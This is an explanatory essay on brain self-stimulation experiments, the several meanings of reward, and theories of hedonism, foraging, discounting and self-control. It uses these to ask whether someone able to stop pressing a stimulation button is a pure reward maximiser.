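# Whether a person who could choose to stop self-stimulating is still behaving as a pure reward maximiser

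## Self-stimulation, reward and the ability to stop

Self-stimulation means delivering electrical or light stimulation to one's own brain, usually by pressing a button or lever. Rats in a Montreal laboratory first did it in 1953. Many other animals have done it since, as have some human patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons. Stimulation at certain brain sites is so attractive that an animal will press for it thousands of times an hour.

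Self-stimulation bears on an old question about motivation because the button separates reward from most of what usually comes with it. A person who goes out to dinner may want the food, the company or the pleasure of the evening, and it is hard to tell which. A person who presses the button gets the stimulation and little else. On one view of human motivation, people always do what they expect to bring them the most reward, and they want nothing else for its own sake. A person who fits that description is a pure reward maximiser. The question is whether the fact that someone could stop pressing the button, whether or not they do, shows that they are not one. The answer depends largely on what "reward" and "could" mean, and the rats are a good place to start with both.

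### Olds and Milner's discovery

In the autumn of 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with no experience of animal work, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University. Hebb asked a graduate student, Peter Milner, to teach him how to put electrodes into the brains of rats. Olds aimed his at the reticular activating system, a part of the brainstem involved in arousal. Milner recalls in an autobiographical chapter that Olds let the rat wander on a bench top, gave it bursts of current with a hand-held switch, and noticed that it went back to the place where the current had come on. Milner was doubtful because he and a fellow student had stimulated the same region before, and their rats had avoided the places where it happened. He tried to reproduce the effect at Olds's coordinates and failed. An X-ray of the rat's head then showed that Olds's electrode had missed its target and that its tip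 was well forward of it, somewhere near the septal area.

Milner had told Olds that he would believe in a reward if the rat would work for it, so he built a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that an animal can press to obtain something. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes at length Olds's 1956 description of the outcome. After a few minutes of learning, the first rat in the box stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. Half an hour later the experimenter cut the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When the current was back on, one shock that it had not pressed for was enough to start it pressing again.

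Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported the effect in a larger group of rats. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes how they compared a three-hour period in which pressing the lever delivered current with a half-hour period in which it did nothing, counting the thirty-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They took a site to be rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on, and punishing if it pressed less. At many sites the current made no difference.

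Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported the rates that made the work famous. The pedal was hard for a rat to avoid stepping on, so even without current the animals pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. With the electrode at a rewarding site, they pressed it 200 or more times an hour, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and up to 7,000 in one region of the midbrain. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and a rat that held the pedal down got nothing further until it let go and pressed again. In these experiments, then, a rat had to press again every second or so to continue the stimulation, and all it had to do to stop was not press again.

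Olds found that rats learned to run a maze to reach the stimulation pedal, even when their last shock was many hours in the past. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, but only 12 by the fourth. This suggests that the rats were seeking the stimulation. When rats pressed the pedal in a box, the current may have merely excited them, since almost any movement there worked the pedal, or each shock may have created an urge that the next one relieved. Neither explanation accounts for the faster maze runs, because the rats had had no recent shock to excite or irritate them.

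This was hard to reconcile with the theory then dominant in psychology, that a reward always eases some discomfort such as hunger or pain. The rats seemed to be seeking excitation for its own sake, and some gave up food for it almost entirely. "Pleasure" was the obvious word for this, and the Montreal Star put "Pleasure Area" in its front-page headline in March 1954, months before the scientific paper appeared. Olds himself titled his 1956 Scientific American article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. His paper with Milner has the more careful phrase "positive reinforcement" in its title, but few readers would have noticed a difference. Norgren (2015), a former student in Olds's laboratory, recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that psychologists of the time treated reinforcement as a synonym of reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. Nobody had measured what the rats felt, and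 their pleasure was inferred from the pressing.

### Four meanings of "reward"

That inference runs together things that researchers now keep apart. At least four of them go by the name of reward.

A reinforcer is anything that strengthens the behaviour it follows, whether or not anybody enjoys it. Counts of lever presses measure this strengthening directly. A reward signal is a quantity in a brain or computer model from which the agent learns what its actions are worth. Pleasure is the felt enjoyment of an experience. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes how neuroscientists distinguish pleasure from the motivation to have the experience again. In theories of choice, "reward" often means anything the chooser values about an option.

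Rats also value things in this last sense. In *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, Arvanitogiannis reviews experiments in which rats chose between a sugar solution and brain stimulation. They took the sugar when the stimulation was weak and switched to the stimulation as the experimenters increased it. When the experimenters added some stimulation to the sugar, the rats switched only at a stronger current on the other side. Arvanitogiannis concludes that rats compare the two on a common scale, much as a shopper compares different goods by price.

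A statement about reward can be true in one of these senses and false in another. When a rat has learned to press and is pressing steadily, the stimulation is still a reinforcer, because the pressing soon ends if the experimenter cuts the current. The dopamine signal may not persist in the same way. In 1999, Garris and colleagues measured dopamine in a region that many consider central to reward. As Arvanitogiannis reports the result, dopamine release was associated with the animals' ability to learn self-stimulation, but no dopamine was found outside the cells during self-stimulation itself. He takes this to fit the hypothesis that dopamine is a teaching signal. If that is right, a practised rat keeps receiving the reinforcer after the signal has fallen away. Whether the rat feels any pleasure is a separate question, which can't be answered from either its pressing or its dopamine.

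### What a pure reward maximiser is

The idea of maximising reward has an exact form in the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from a numerical reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, state it for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. In a simpler notation, the quantity such an agent maximises is

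V(π) = E[ γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + … ]

Here π (pi) is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. "Press whenever the button is in reach" is a policy, and so is "press until six o'clock and then go home". The agent receives reward r₁ at the first moment, r₂ at the second, and so on. Each γ (gamma) is a weight between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the reward at that moment counts. The weights usually shrink over time, which is called discounting, and they have to shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. E stands for expectation. The agent rarely knows what will follow from a policy, so it averages over the possible outcomes, counting each according to how probable it thinks that outcome is. V(π) is the value of the policy, and a reward maximiser follows the policy with the highest value.

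Suppose that pressing would bring 10 units of reward in the next hour but only 1 in the hour after, because the person would have missed dinner and have a headache, while stopping would bring 4 units and then 8. A reward maximiser who counted both hours in full would stop, since stopping would be worth 12 units in total and pressing 11. If the maximiser counted the second hour at half its value, pressing would be worth 10.5 and stopping 8, so the maximiser would press.

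The claim that people maximise reward has content only if the r's measure something we could in principle find out without first looking at what the person chose, such as the reward signal or felt pleasure. If the r's stood for whatever the chooser values, then somebody who gave up the button to sit with a sick friend would thereby show that sitting with the friend was more rewarding, and the same would go for any other choice. The claim would then be true by definition, and no behaviour could count against it.

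The phrase "pure reward maximiser" combines two claims. The claim about behaviour is that the person always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The claim about motive is that reward is the only thing the person wants for its own sake, and that they want everything else only as a means to it. Philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake a final desire.

A person can maximise reward without wanting only reward, and the reverse is also possible. A father sits up all night with a feverish child because he wants the child to be comfortable. He would have been miserable anywhere else, so it may be that no other choice would have brought him more reward. His behaviour then maximises reward, though reward was not what he wanted. Conversely, a man who cares only about his own pleasure might fail to maximise reward because he knows which evening would please him most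 but drifts into another out of habit.

Majha and colleagues base their definitions on an agent's policy because its behaviour is what ultimately matters to them. This is reasonable for engineers who need to predict a machine, but it leaves out much of what we want to know about a person with a button, including their reasons for pressing it or putting it down.

### Three people with a button

Three hypothetical people each have an electrode at a rewarding site and a working button to stimulate it. Nora could stop but keeps pressing. Paul chooses to stop and doesn't start again, even though his button still works, which is a case of voluntary cessation. Irene sincerely decides to stop but is pressing again an hour later.

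The ability to stop is the capacity to do so if one decided to or had a good enough reason. Nora has this ability and is not using it. That does not by itself count against her being a pure reward maximiser, because a maximiser has the ability too. Its policy covers situations that have not arisen, and in some of those stopping would bring more reward on balance. In an experiment by Olds, rats could stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever and three more stimulations. They went back and forth while he raised the shock to their feet. They bore more pain for this than rats that had gone a day without food would bear for a meal, but when the shock was strong enough they stopped crossing. Reward and the avoidance of pain are enough to explain why they stopped.

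Whether Nora is a pure reward maximiser depends on what she would stop for. If she would put the button down only for something that promised more reward, or because the pressing began to hurt, then everything about her so far fits the definition. But if she would put it down to help her sister, even while expecting less reward for herself over the rest of her life, then she is already not a pure reward maximiser while pressing, although nothing she has done today shows it.

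Paul did stop. He may have expected, like the maximiser in the two-hour example, that stopping would bring him more reward in the end. Or he may have stopped for the sake of something else, perhaps his work, and accepted less reward. An observer cannot tell which from seeing him put the button down. The observer would also have to know what he wanted and what he expected from stopping and from continuing.

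Irene is harder to classify, because she decided to stop pressing the button and then relapsed. Her decision is evidence that she saw some reason not to press, though that reason might have been a greater reward later. Her relapse is evidence of a strong urge to press, but it is doubtful whether it shows what she wants overall. It is also unclear whether she lacks the ability to stop, since she failed to carry out her decision but might drop the button at once if the house caught fire. Her pressing is compulsive if a sufficiently strong drive to press persists despite her decision or despite strong reasons to stop, but theories of compulsion disagree about how strong that drive must be.

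There are three main views of what motivates these people. The first is that stopping is itself a reward-seeking choice, and Paul put the button down because he expected more reward without it. The second is that people want some things other than reward for their own sake, such as a friend's welfare or the completion of a piece of work, and Paul may have acted on one of these desires. The third is that reward trains people's desires but is not what those desires aim at, so even Nora, whose habit of pressing is a product of reward, need not be pressing to get it.

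## The view that stopping is itself chosen for reward

Psychological hedonism is the doctrine that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are the only things anyone wants for their own sake. If it is true, Paul put down his button for the same kind of reason that Nora keeps hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), hedonist claims were prominent in the psychology, economics and philosophy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and fell out of favour in the twentieth. Brain science has since restored some of pleasure's former importance in explanations of behaviour.

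### Morillo's argument

Carolyn Morillo, a philosopher at the University of New Orleans, rebuilt hedonism on the kind of research that Olds began. She did so first in *The Reward Event and Motivation*, a 1990 article in The Journal of Philosophy, and then at book length in *Contingent Creatures* (1995). A reward event is an event in the brain's reward system, such as an electrode at the right site sets off directly. Morillo holds that it is the only thing we want for its own sake. A reconstruction of her argument needs four premises:

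1. We want some things only as means to others, but such a chain has to end in something we want for its own sake.
2. Pleasure is a distinct quality of experience, separable from the thoughts and sensations that usually come with it.
3. A reward event, which we feel as pleasure, can motivate us by itself, even when it brings nothing else we want.
4. Nothing else can motivate us to pursue it unless it brings a reward event or we expect it to.

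On this view, we want reward events for their own sake and everything else as a means to them. Choosing to stop is also motivated, so anyone who stops by choice must expect to gain reward by doing so.

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives an example of how a chain of wants ends. He wants to walk into a pub to order a beer, to order it so he can drink it, and to drink it so he can taste it. He has no further reason for wanting to taste it. On Morillo's theory, however, he wants to taste it for the pleasure it gives.

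That link requires pleasure to be something more than the taste, and many philosophers have doubted that it is. A massage, a crossword puzzle and a warm beach don't seem to have any one feeling in common. Heathwood concludes that a sensation is pleasant because the person who has it wants it for its own sake. If he is right, saying that Nora wants the stimulation because it is pleasant explains very little, since its being pleasant would consist in her wanting it. Morillo needs the wanting to follow from the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly defends her. Looking hard for a feeling may weaken it, so even if careful people find no common feeling in all their pleasures, that does not prove there is none.

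The evidence that a reward event can motivate by itself comes from self-stimulation. Olds's rats ran a maze to reach a pedal that gave them no food, water or company. It is less certain that they enjoyed what they got. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since found that the pull towards a reward, which he calls "wanting", and the enjoyment of it depend on partly separate brain systems. "Reward event" may therefore refer to two different events, and the one that keeps a rat pressing may not be the one that feels good. This is a serious difficulty for a theory that equates them, but it does not settle what people seek. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, reports that there seems to be no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something while believing that they will get no pleasure from it. Even Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy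 and Neuroscience, Working Together*, finds Berridge's arguments against hedonism unsuccessful as they stand.

This view depends mostly on the claim that nothing motivates without a reward event, which self-stimulation cannot establish. A man who would walk a mile only for money has shown that money can motivate him, but he may still visit his mother for other reasons. Morillo treats hedonism as an empirical theory, and Heathwood remarks that few hedonists think it is a necessary truth. Hedonists would therefore have to show that the reward system is involved whenever people pursue anything. Even then, reward need not be what we want. Garson distinguishes what a desire is for from what sustains it, and reward could sustain a desire without being its object.

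So Morillo's argument shows that Paul could have stopped for reward, but it doesn't prove that he did. The case is stronger if reward-seeking can also explain when people stop.

### Leaving a source that runs down

George Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion*, argues that we must have some way to weigh any behaviour against any other that might replace it, and that the options compete on expected reward. He calls a choice deliberate only if the person could have rejected it. On this view, the ability to stop is part of how a reward-seeker chooses.

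A person who presses the button forgoes the reward from the best available alternative. A maximiser stops when that reward is greater than what the button gives, however pleasant the button still is.

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out a version of this rule, the marginal value theorem, for animals whose food lies in patches with empty ground between them. A baboon picking corn kernels off the ground finds fewer per minute the longer it stays, because the remaining kernels are harder to find. It wastes time on a nearly empty patch if it moves on too late, and spends too much of the day walking if it moves on too early.

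Let g(t) be the food that the animal collects in t minutes at one patch, and let τ (tau) be the time it takes to walk to the next. If all the patches are alike, its average intake over the whole cycle of walking and feeding is g(t)/(t + τ). This is highest when the animal leaves at the time t for which

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + τ)

The left side is the rate of food intake at that moment, and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle, including walking. Staying raises the average as long as the next minute in the patch will bring in more food than the average minute, and lowers it once the next minute will bring in less. The best time to leave is when the two rates are equal, which is usually before the food in the patch runs out.

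A person choosing between a button and one steady alternative has a simpler problem, because the alternative pays the same whenever they turn to it. Suppose that after t minutes of pressing the button yields 10·e^(−t/30) units of reward a minute. It starts at 10 and fades with use, and it does not recover. The alternative, perhaps an evening with friends, yields a steady 4. A maximiser presses until the two rates are equal:

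10·e^(−t/30) = 4, so t = 30·ln(2.5), or about 27.5 minutes

By then the button has given 180 units of reward. If the person has an hour, spending the remaining 32.5 minutes with friends adds 130, for a total of 310. Pressing for the whole hour would have given about 259, and never pressing would have given 240. When the person stops, the button is still giving reward at 40 per cent of its initial rate.

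Whether and when the maximiser stops depends on the numbers. If the button yields a constant 10, the yield never falls to 4, so the maximiser never stops. If each minute of pressing also subtracts 7 units, for example through pain, the net yield is only 3 from the start, so the maximiser stops at once.

| Button's yield per minute | Added cost per minute | Alternative's yield per minute | When the maximiser stops |
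|---|---|---|---|
| 10, fading | 0 | 2 | after 48.3 minutes |
| 10, fading | 0 | 4 | after 27.5 minutes |
| 10, fading | 0 | 8 | after 6.7 minutes |
| 10, fading | 2 | 4 | after 15.3 minutes |
| 10, fading or constant | 7 | 4 | at once |
| 10, constant | 0 | 4 | never |

Charnov's full rule applies if the alternative is a fresh button somewhere else. With an endless supply of these fading buttons, each ten minutes' walk from the last, the maximiser would leave each one after about 21.6 minutes. If the walk took half an hour, the maximiser would stay for about 34.4 minutes. The same person should therefore stay longer at the same button when the next one is further away.

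Predictions like these give the reward-seeking view some testable content, and the animal evidence for them is fairly good. In *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) reviewed the tests of simple foraging models and found the models reasonably well supported. They also expected the models to need a lot of modification where an animal's returns can't be counted in energy alone. A person's returns from an evening with friends can't be counted that way. In *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil use the theorem as a benchmark and, when an animal departs from it, infer that other factors are influencing its behaviour. In a person, such a factor might be a desire for something other than reward, or a reward that nobody had measured.

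A maximiser sometimes has a reason to stop even for an alternative that looks worse, because it does not yet know what the alternative is worth. Suppose the button yields a steady 6 units a minute and there is an hour to fill. An unfamiliar activity has one chance in four of yielding 12 a minute and otherwise yields 2, which averages 4.5. Five minutes are enough to find out which it is, and the person can always return to the button. Those five minutes yield 7.5 fewer units on average than pressing would, but one time in four the person then gets 12 units a minute instead of 6 for the remaining 55 minutes. Pressing throughout brings 360 units, and trying the activity first brings 435 on average. Exploring therefore has the higher expected reward, although an observer who knew only the averages would see someone leave a better source for a worse one.

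### Reward as the reduction of a need

In these examples the yields are simply given. A theory of stopping ought to explain why a reward fades, preferably without looking at when people stop. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body. They describe an animal's internal state, H, by quantities such as its glucose level and temperature, each of which has a setpoint, the level that is best for the animal. The drive, D(H), measures how far the state is from those setpoints. If eating or drinking something changes the state by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

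r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that thirst is a person's only need, that drive is the square of the water deficit, and that the person is 5 units short. Each sip supplies one unit. The first sip lowers the drive from 25 to 16, which gives a reward of 9. The next four give rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A sixth would take the person past the setpoint and give a reward of −1, so a reward maximiser stops after five. The reward falls because the person's deficit shrinks, even though the water is as good as it was at the start and need not have run out.

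Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, as long as an animal discounts future rewards, the policy that maximises its reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoints. Without discounting, the proof fails. Each reward is the drive before an action minus the drive after it, so when all rewards count equally, the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal that drank at noon would earn no more reward than one that stayed parched until evening and then drank the same amount.

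Keramati and Gutkin tested the model against an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters replaced the green key with a yellow one. In one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals pecked more and more before tailing off. In the other group, it delivered the same amount of water straight to the stomach, and the animals never took up pecking the key. In the model, pecking in the first group rises as the animals learn what the key does and falls as they approach the setpoint. To explain the second group, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals judge from taste and other sensations in the mouth how much a drink will reduce their need. Water they could not taste had no reward value, though it did count towards satiation. When an animal stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water it had received,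 by either route.

Keramati and Gutkin observe that theories of conditioning are nearly circular, because in them animals seek reward, and reward is often defined as what animals seek. We can measure a water deficit before the animal makes any choice, which helps keep the claim that animals maximise reward from being true by definition. If an animal already past its setpoint kept drinking plain water, that would count against the theory.

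Brain stimulation fits the theory less easily, because it supplies no water, sugar or warmth. Keramati and Gutkin do have a device for rewards that outrun need, which they introduce to explain overeating. For very palatable foods they add a term T to the reward:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the drink in the example were delicious enough that T was 4, the sixth sip would be worth 3 and the seventh 1. The drinker would stop after seven sips, two past the setpoint, because the discomfort added by an eighth would outweigh its taste. In the paper's simulations, agents given palatable food also ate more and settled above the setpoint.

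A button would be the extreme case, in which K is zero and the whole reward is T. Pressing it then meets no need, so it cannot fully satisfy one, and overshooting does not make it unpleasant. An online textbook's page on *pleasure and pain* describes a rat that pressed a bar about every two seconds for 20 days, or about 850,000 times. If that is accurate, the effect of the stimulation can hardly have faded much.

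Other needs grow while a person presses the button. Suppose each press is always worth 10 units of reward, and the person compares only the next press with the next sip of water. A sip is worth 9 units when the person's water deficit is 5 and 11 when it is 6. The person stops for water when the deficit reaches 6, takes one sip, and goes back to the button still thirsty. The person has stopped voluntarily in a sense, but only very briefly. For those of Olds's rats that gave up food, hunger apparently never made a meal worth more than pressing the pedal.

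A true reward maximiser would consider later rewards as well as the next one. Someone who foresaw that self-stimulating all day would make them ill could stop for that reason alone, although they might not manage to when a later reward conflicts with a present one.

Most people would put the button down not only to drink but also for their work, their families or a football match, none of which obviously restores a bodily setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin can explain part of this through learning, since money comes to have value by predicting things that do meet needs. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explores both learned rewards of this kind and social learning, in which people learn from others what to value. Ainslie goes further and proposes that people produce a great deal of reward for themselves. He argues that memory, fantasy and thoughts of the future must generate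 reward, or they could not compete for our attention. If so, Paul might get more reward from sitting in an empty room planning a book than he did from the button, but nobody could work out how much from his water balance. A theory that relies less on bodily needs can cover more of human life, but it also makes it harder to find out what an alternative is worth without seeing whether people choose it.

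### Stopping while the button is still best

A reward-seeker can thus stop because the button has become less rewarding, because pressing it hurts or will hurt later, because something else is more rewarding, or to find out whether something else is. Anyone who stops for one of these reasons is behaving as a maximiser should. The only difficult case for this view is a person who stops while believing that the button is still their best source of reward, with all later effects counted. The person's own estimate is what matters, because someone who leaves a good button wrongly expecting a better evening elsewhere is still pursuing reward.

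Suppose Paul's button yields a constant 10 units of reward a minute and has no bad after-effects. He has often sat with a sick friend and expects doing so again to yield 4 units a minute, with nothing to make up the difference later. He puts the button down and goes to the friend. If those really are his expectations, he is knowingly giving up 6 units a minute and is not a pure reward maximiser.

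A hedonist will doubt the figures, because Paul might feel guilty if he stayed. If the guilt took away 7 units a minute, the button would give him only 3, and he should leave at once. This may well be true of many people who visit the sick. It is a substantial claim about Paul as long as there is some evidence of the guilt other than his leaving. Without such evidence, critics can object that nothing could refute the account. They can also adapt Joseph Butler's old reply to the hedonists and argue that Paul would hardly feel guilty about his friend unless he already cared about something besides his own pleasure.

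Another defence is to accept the figures and change the theory. In *Human Motives* (2024), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a version of hedonism in which people need not believe that what they choose will bring them pleasure. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he writes that when a person imagines an action and its outcome, the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents the option. The person then decides by comparing options that already feel more or less good. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, similarly treats desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire, the most widely held theory is instead that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it, and that pleasant feelings commonly accompany desire.

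Carruthers's theory can easily explain why Paul leaves the button to visit his sick friend. Paul pictures the friend's face when he walks in, and this pleases him more than the thought of another hour with the button, even if he doesn't expect to enjoy the afternoon. But people do not always enjoy what they like to imagine. Garson's example is revenge, which a person may enjoy imagining while knowing that they would probably not enjoy carrying it out. Somebody who always chose the option that was most pleasant to imagine would therefore sometimes knowingly choose less reward over their life as a whole. If Paul chose this way, pleasure moved him to put the button down, but he was not maximising his expected reward.

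## How a reward-seeker could resist a reward that still tempts

Smokers turn down cigarettes they crave. If people always take the option that appeals to them most at the moment of choice, it is hard to see how they do this, or how anyone could put the button down while still longing to press it. A theory based on reward has to explain how people resist and why they often fail, as Irene does when she relapses. Many such explanations start from how a reward loses value with delay.

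### Why preferences reverse

Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. If A is the size of the reward, D its delay in days and d the fraction of value left after one day, then

V = A·d^D

In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie cites experiments on people and other animals that suggest a different curve, called hyperbolic:

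V = A/(1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that.

Suppose Irene plays in a string quartet. If she practises this evening, the rehearsal in three days will bring her 16 units of reward. If she spends the evening pressing the button, she gets 5 units at once and nothing from the rehearsal. The table shows what each option is worth to her if k is 1 per day, and if she instead discounts exponentially, with each day of delay halving a reward's value.

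| | Button | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, choosing now | 5 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, five days ahead | 0.83 | 1.78 |
| Exponential, choosing now | 5 | 2 |
| Exponential, five days ahead | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Adding five days of delay divides both exponential values by 32, so the button is still worth more. On the hyperbolic curve, the same delay divides the button's value by 6 but the rehearsal's by only 2.25, so the rehearsal is now worth more. Irene therefore sincerely plans to practise. About nine hours before the evening begins, her preference switches to the button, although she has learned nothing new. If she were slightly more patient, with a k of 0.76, it would switch only in the last hour or so.

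At each moment, Irene prefers the policy with the highest value by her own weights, but the policy that is best on Monday is no longer best on Saturday. She is always maximising reward in this sense, yet she ends up with 5 units instead of 16. If she foresees this, she has a reason to put the button out of her reach, as one patient reportedly did by asking others to keep her stimulator. An exponential discounter would never need to guard against such a change in preference.

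The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is mixed. Ainslie acknowledges that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones do. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate.

Don Ross, in a reply printed with the paper, argues that what looks like impatience in animals may be a response to uncertainty. A bee that feeds at a safe patch now, for example, doesn't know whether a wasp is waiting at a richer one. In a simple model, an animal thinks it may lose a future reward at some constant but unknown daily rate. If its guesses about that rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives D days is exactly 1/(1 + kD). But after five days without a loss, the animal should lower its estimate of the risk. At the moment of choice, the 16 units would then be worth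 10.7 to it, and it would not switch to the 5. So this kind of uncertainty can produce the curve, but it doesn't explain why Irene relapses.

In his reply, John Monterosso suggests another source of reversals. Two people dependent on opioids can each order heroin for delivery in an hour. One is in withdrawal now, and the other is comfortable but knows that withdrawal will have begun by then. On Ainslie's theory, they should be equally motivated to order, since the heroin will be worth the same to both when it arrives. Monterosso doubts that they would be. If he is right, Irene's state when she chooses can also change her preference.

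### Bargaining with one's future selves

The quartet rehearses every four days, so Irene will face the same choice again. Suppose she looks at three such evenings together and considers only two policies:

Press every time: 5 + 5/5 + 5/9 = 6.56

Practise every time: 16/4 + 16/8 + 16/12 = 7.33

Practising now has the higher total value, even with the button in reach. Grouping choices this way would not help an exponential discounter, because the button would be worth more than practising by the same ratio every evening, and so would still be worth more in total.

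However, Irene does not have to choose for all three evenings at once. By her present weights, her best plan is to press tonight and practise on the other two, which is worth 8.33. She can make the same exception the next evening.

In Ainslie's solution, she treats tonight's choice as evidence of what she will do later. If she presses tonight, she has to expect to press next time too. He compares her situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person on successive evenings. In this game, each player gains by cheating once, but both lose if cheating becomes the pattern.

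Practising tonight gives Irene 1 unit less present value than pressing, while practising on both later evenings gives her 1.78 units more than pressing on both. Practising tonight is therefore worthwhile only if it raises her estimate of the chance that she will practise later by more than 1/1.78, or about 56 percentage points. If she has ten such evenings ahead instead of three, an increase of 22 points is enough.

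Ainslie makes the same point with a thought experiment from Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, this one cigarette is harmless, so she may as well have it too. She has a reason to refuse it only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

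People often turn such bargains into personal rules, like "no pressing on practice evenings". A rule can survive an exception for a birthday, as long as the person can tell that exception apart from excuses available every week. Setman and Kelly, in another reply, suggest that resolve grew out of public promises, which put a person's reputation with others at stake. Someone who makes a private resolution puts their trust in themselves at stake instead.

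This explains why a single lapse can do so much harm. Clinicians have found that drinkers, dieters and smokers who give in after a period of success suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. Ainslie also cites an experiment in which alcoholics felt cravings when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. To limit the damage, a person may stop trying to resist one kind of temptation altogether. If Irene concluded that she couldn't resist the button, she would stop trying to, but another evening of pressing would no longer threaten her confidence in her other resolutions.

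There is little direct experimental support for the bargaining theory. In experiments that asked people to choose between whole series of rewards, some became more patient, but the effects were modest. In another study, 200 adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and said beforehand how much they intended to do and how much they expected to. They showed little awareness that one week's performance predicted the next. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't think of their intentions as resolutions.

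The reward at stake may also be one the mind produces for itself. Ainslie (2013) gives the example of a solitaire player who is one illegal move from winning. The player feels an urge to make the move, but soon learns that cheating makes the game dull. The cards bring no money or praise, so all the player can lose is interest in the game. Ainslie thinks that an appetite limits this kind of reward, and that taking the reward too freely uses up the appetite. Irene's satisfaction in an unbroken record could work in the same way, and she might refuse the button to protect it. But nobody can measure that satisfaction, so it is easy to invoke after the fact to explain a refusal.

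### Effort

In his earlier work, Ainslie treated willpower as resolve alone. His 2021 paper adds suppression, or turning one's attention away from a temptation or refusing to reconsider it. He argues that suppression is tiring because it keeps people from thoughts they would enjoy more, and that it can't last long without resolve.

Resolve, by contrast, can be almost effortless when people are sure they will keep to it. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath reported no urge to smoke that day, and flight attendants reported none during flights, though both groups had strong urges at other times. Massin and Gauchot (2021) reply in *Resolve is always effortful* that these are habits resulting from earlier, effortful resolve. The disagreement is partly about what to call resolve, since Ainslie also thinks such habits result from it.

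Most temptations are harder to refuse than a cigarette on a plane. *Willpower is overrated*, another of the replies, notes that in some studies of daily life, people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time.

### Quitting as part of a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, explain abrupt quitting without any reversal of preference. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock, S, which changes over time according to

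dS/dt = c − δS

Here c is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off but makes another dose more attractive. The person foresees all this, discounts the future exponentially, and chooses the best lifetime plan.

When the link between past and present consumption is strong, moderation can be worse than either extreme. Suppose someone presses at a steady fraction c of the full rate, ignoring withdrawal and discounting. Because past pressing makes present pressing more attractive, let the daily benefit be 10c², and let the daily loss be 9c. The net benefit is then 1 at the full rate, −2 at half the rate and 0 without pressing. If the loss rises to 11c, these become −1, −3 and 0, so a modest increase in the loss changes the best plan from full-time pressing to none at all.

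In Becker and Murphy's full model, quitting is painful for a while, and the planner accepts the pain for a larger gain later. Failed attempts are part of the search for a less painful method. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act once they find a way to make the benefits exceed the costs.

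This could describe Paul, if something had changed to make the button less worthwhile. It fits Irene less well, because a consistent planner would need new information or a change in circumstances to decide at noon to stop and then press at one. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for the model was very fragile. It also reported that smokers cut down after a state had passed a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. Smokers evidently look ahead, but hyperbolic discounters do too, so this finding doesn't favour either theory.

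### Self-control as ordinary choice

Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, deny that self-control needs any special mechanism. On their model, the subjective value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes:

SV = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each a is an attribute, such as pleasure, effort or social approval, and each w is its current weight. The brain samples these values noisily until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold.

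Suppose the button offers 10 units of pleasure and nothing else. Practising offers 2 of pleasure and 8 of musical progress, minus 3 for effort. If all the weights are 1, the button scores 10 and practising scores 7. If Irene looks away from the button and the weight on pleasure falls to a half, the button scores 5 and practising scores 6. Her attention has changed how much the pleasure counts, and she has not needed some other faculty to overpower the desire. Nordli and Hirt, replying to Ainslie, similarly describe resolve and suppression as strategies for changing the strength of competing motives.

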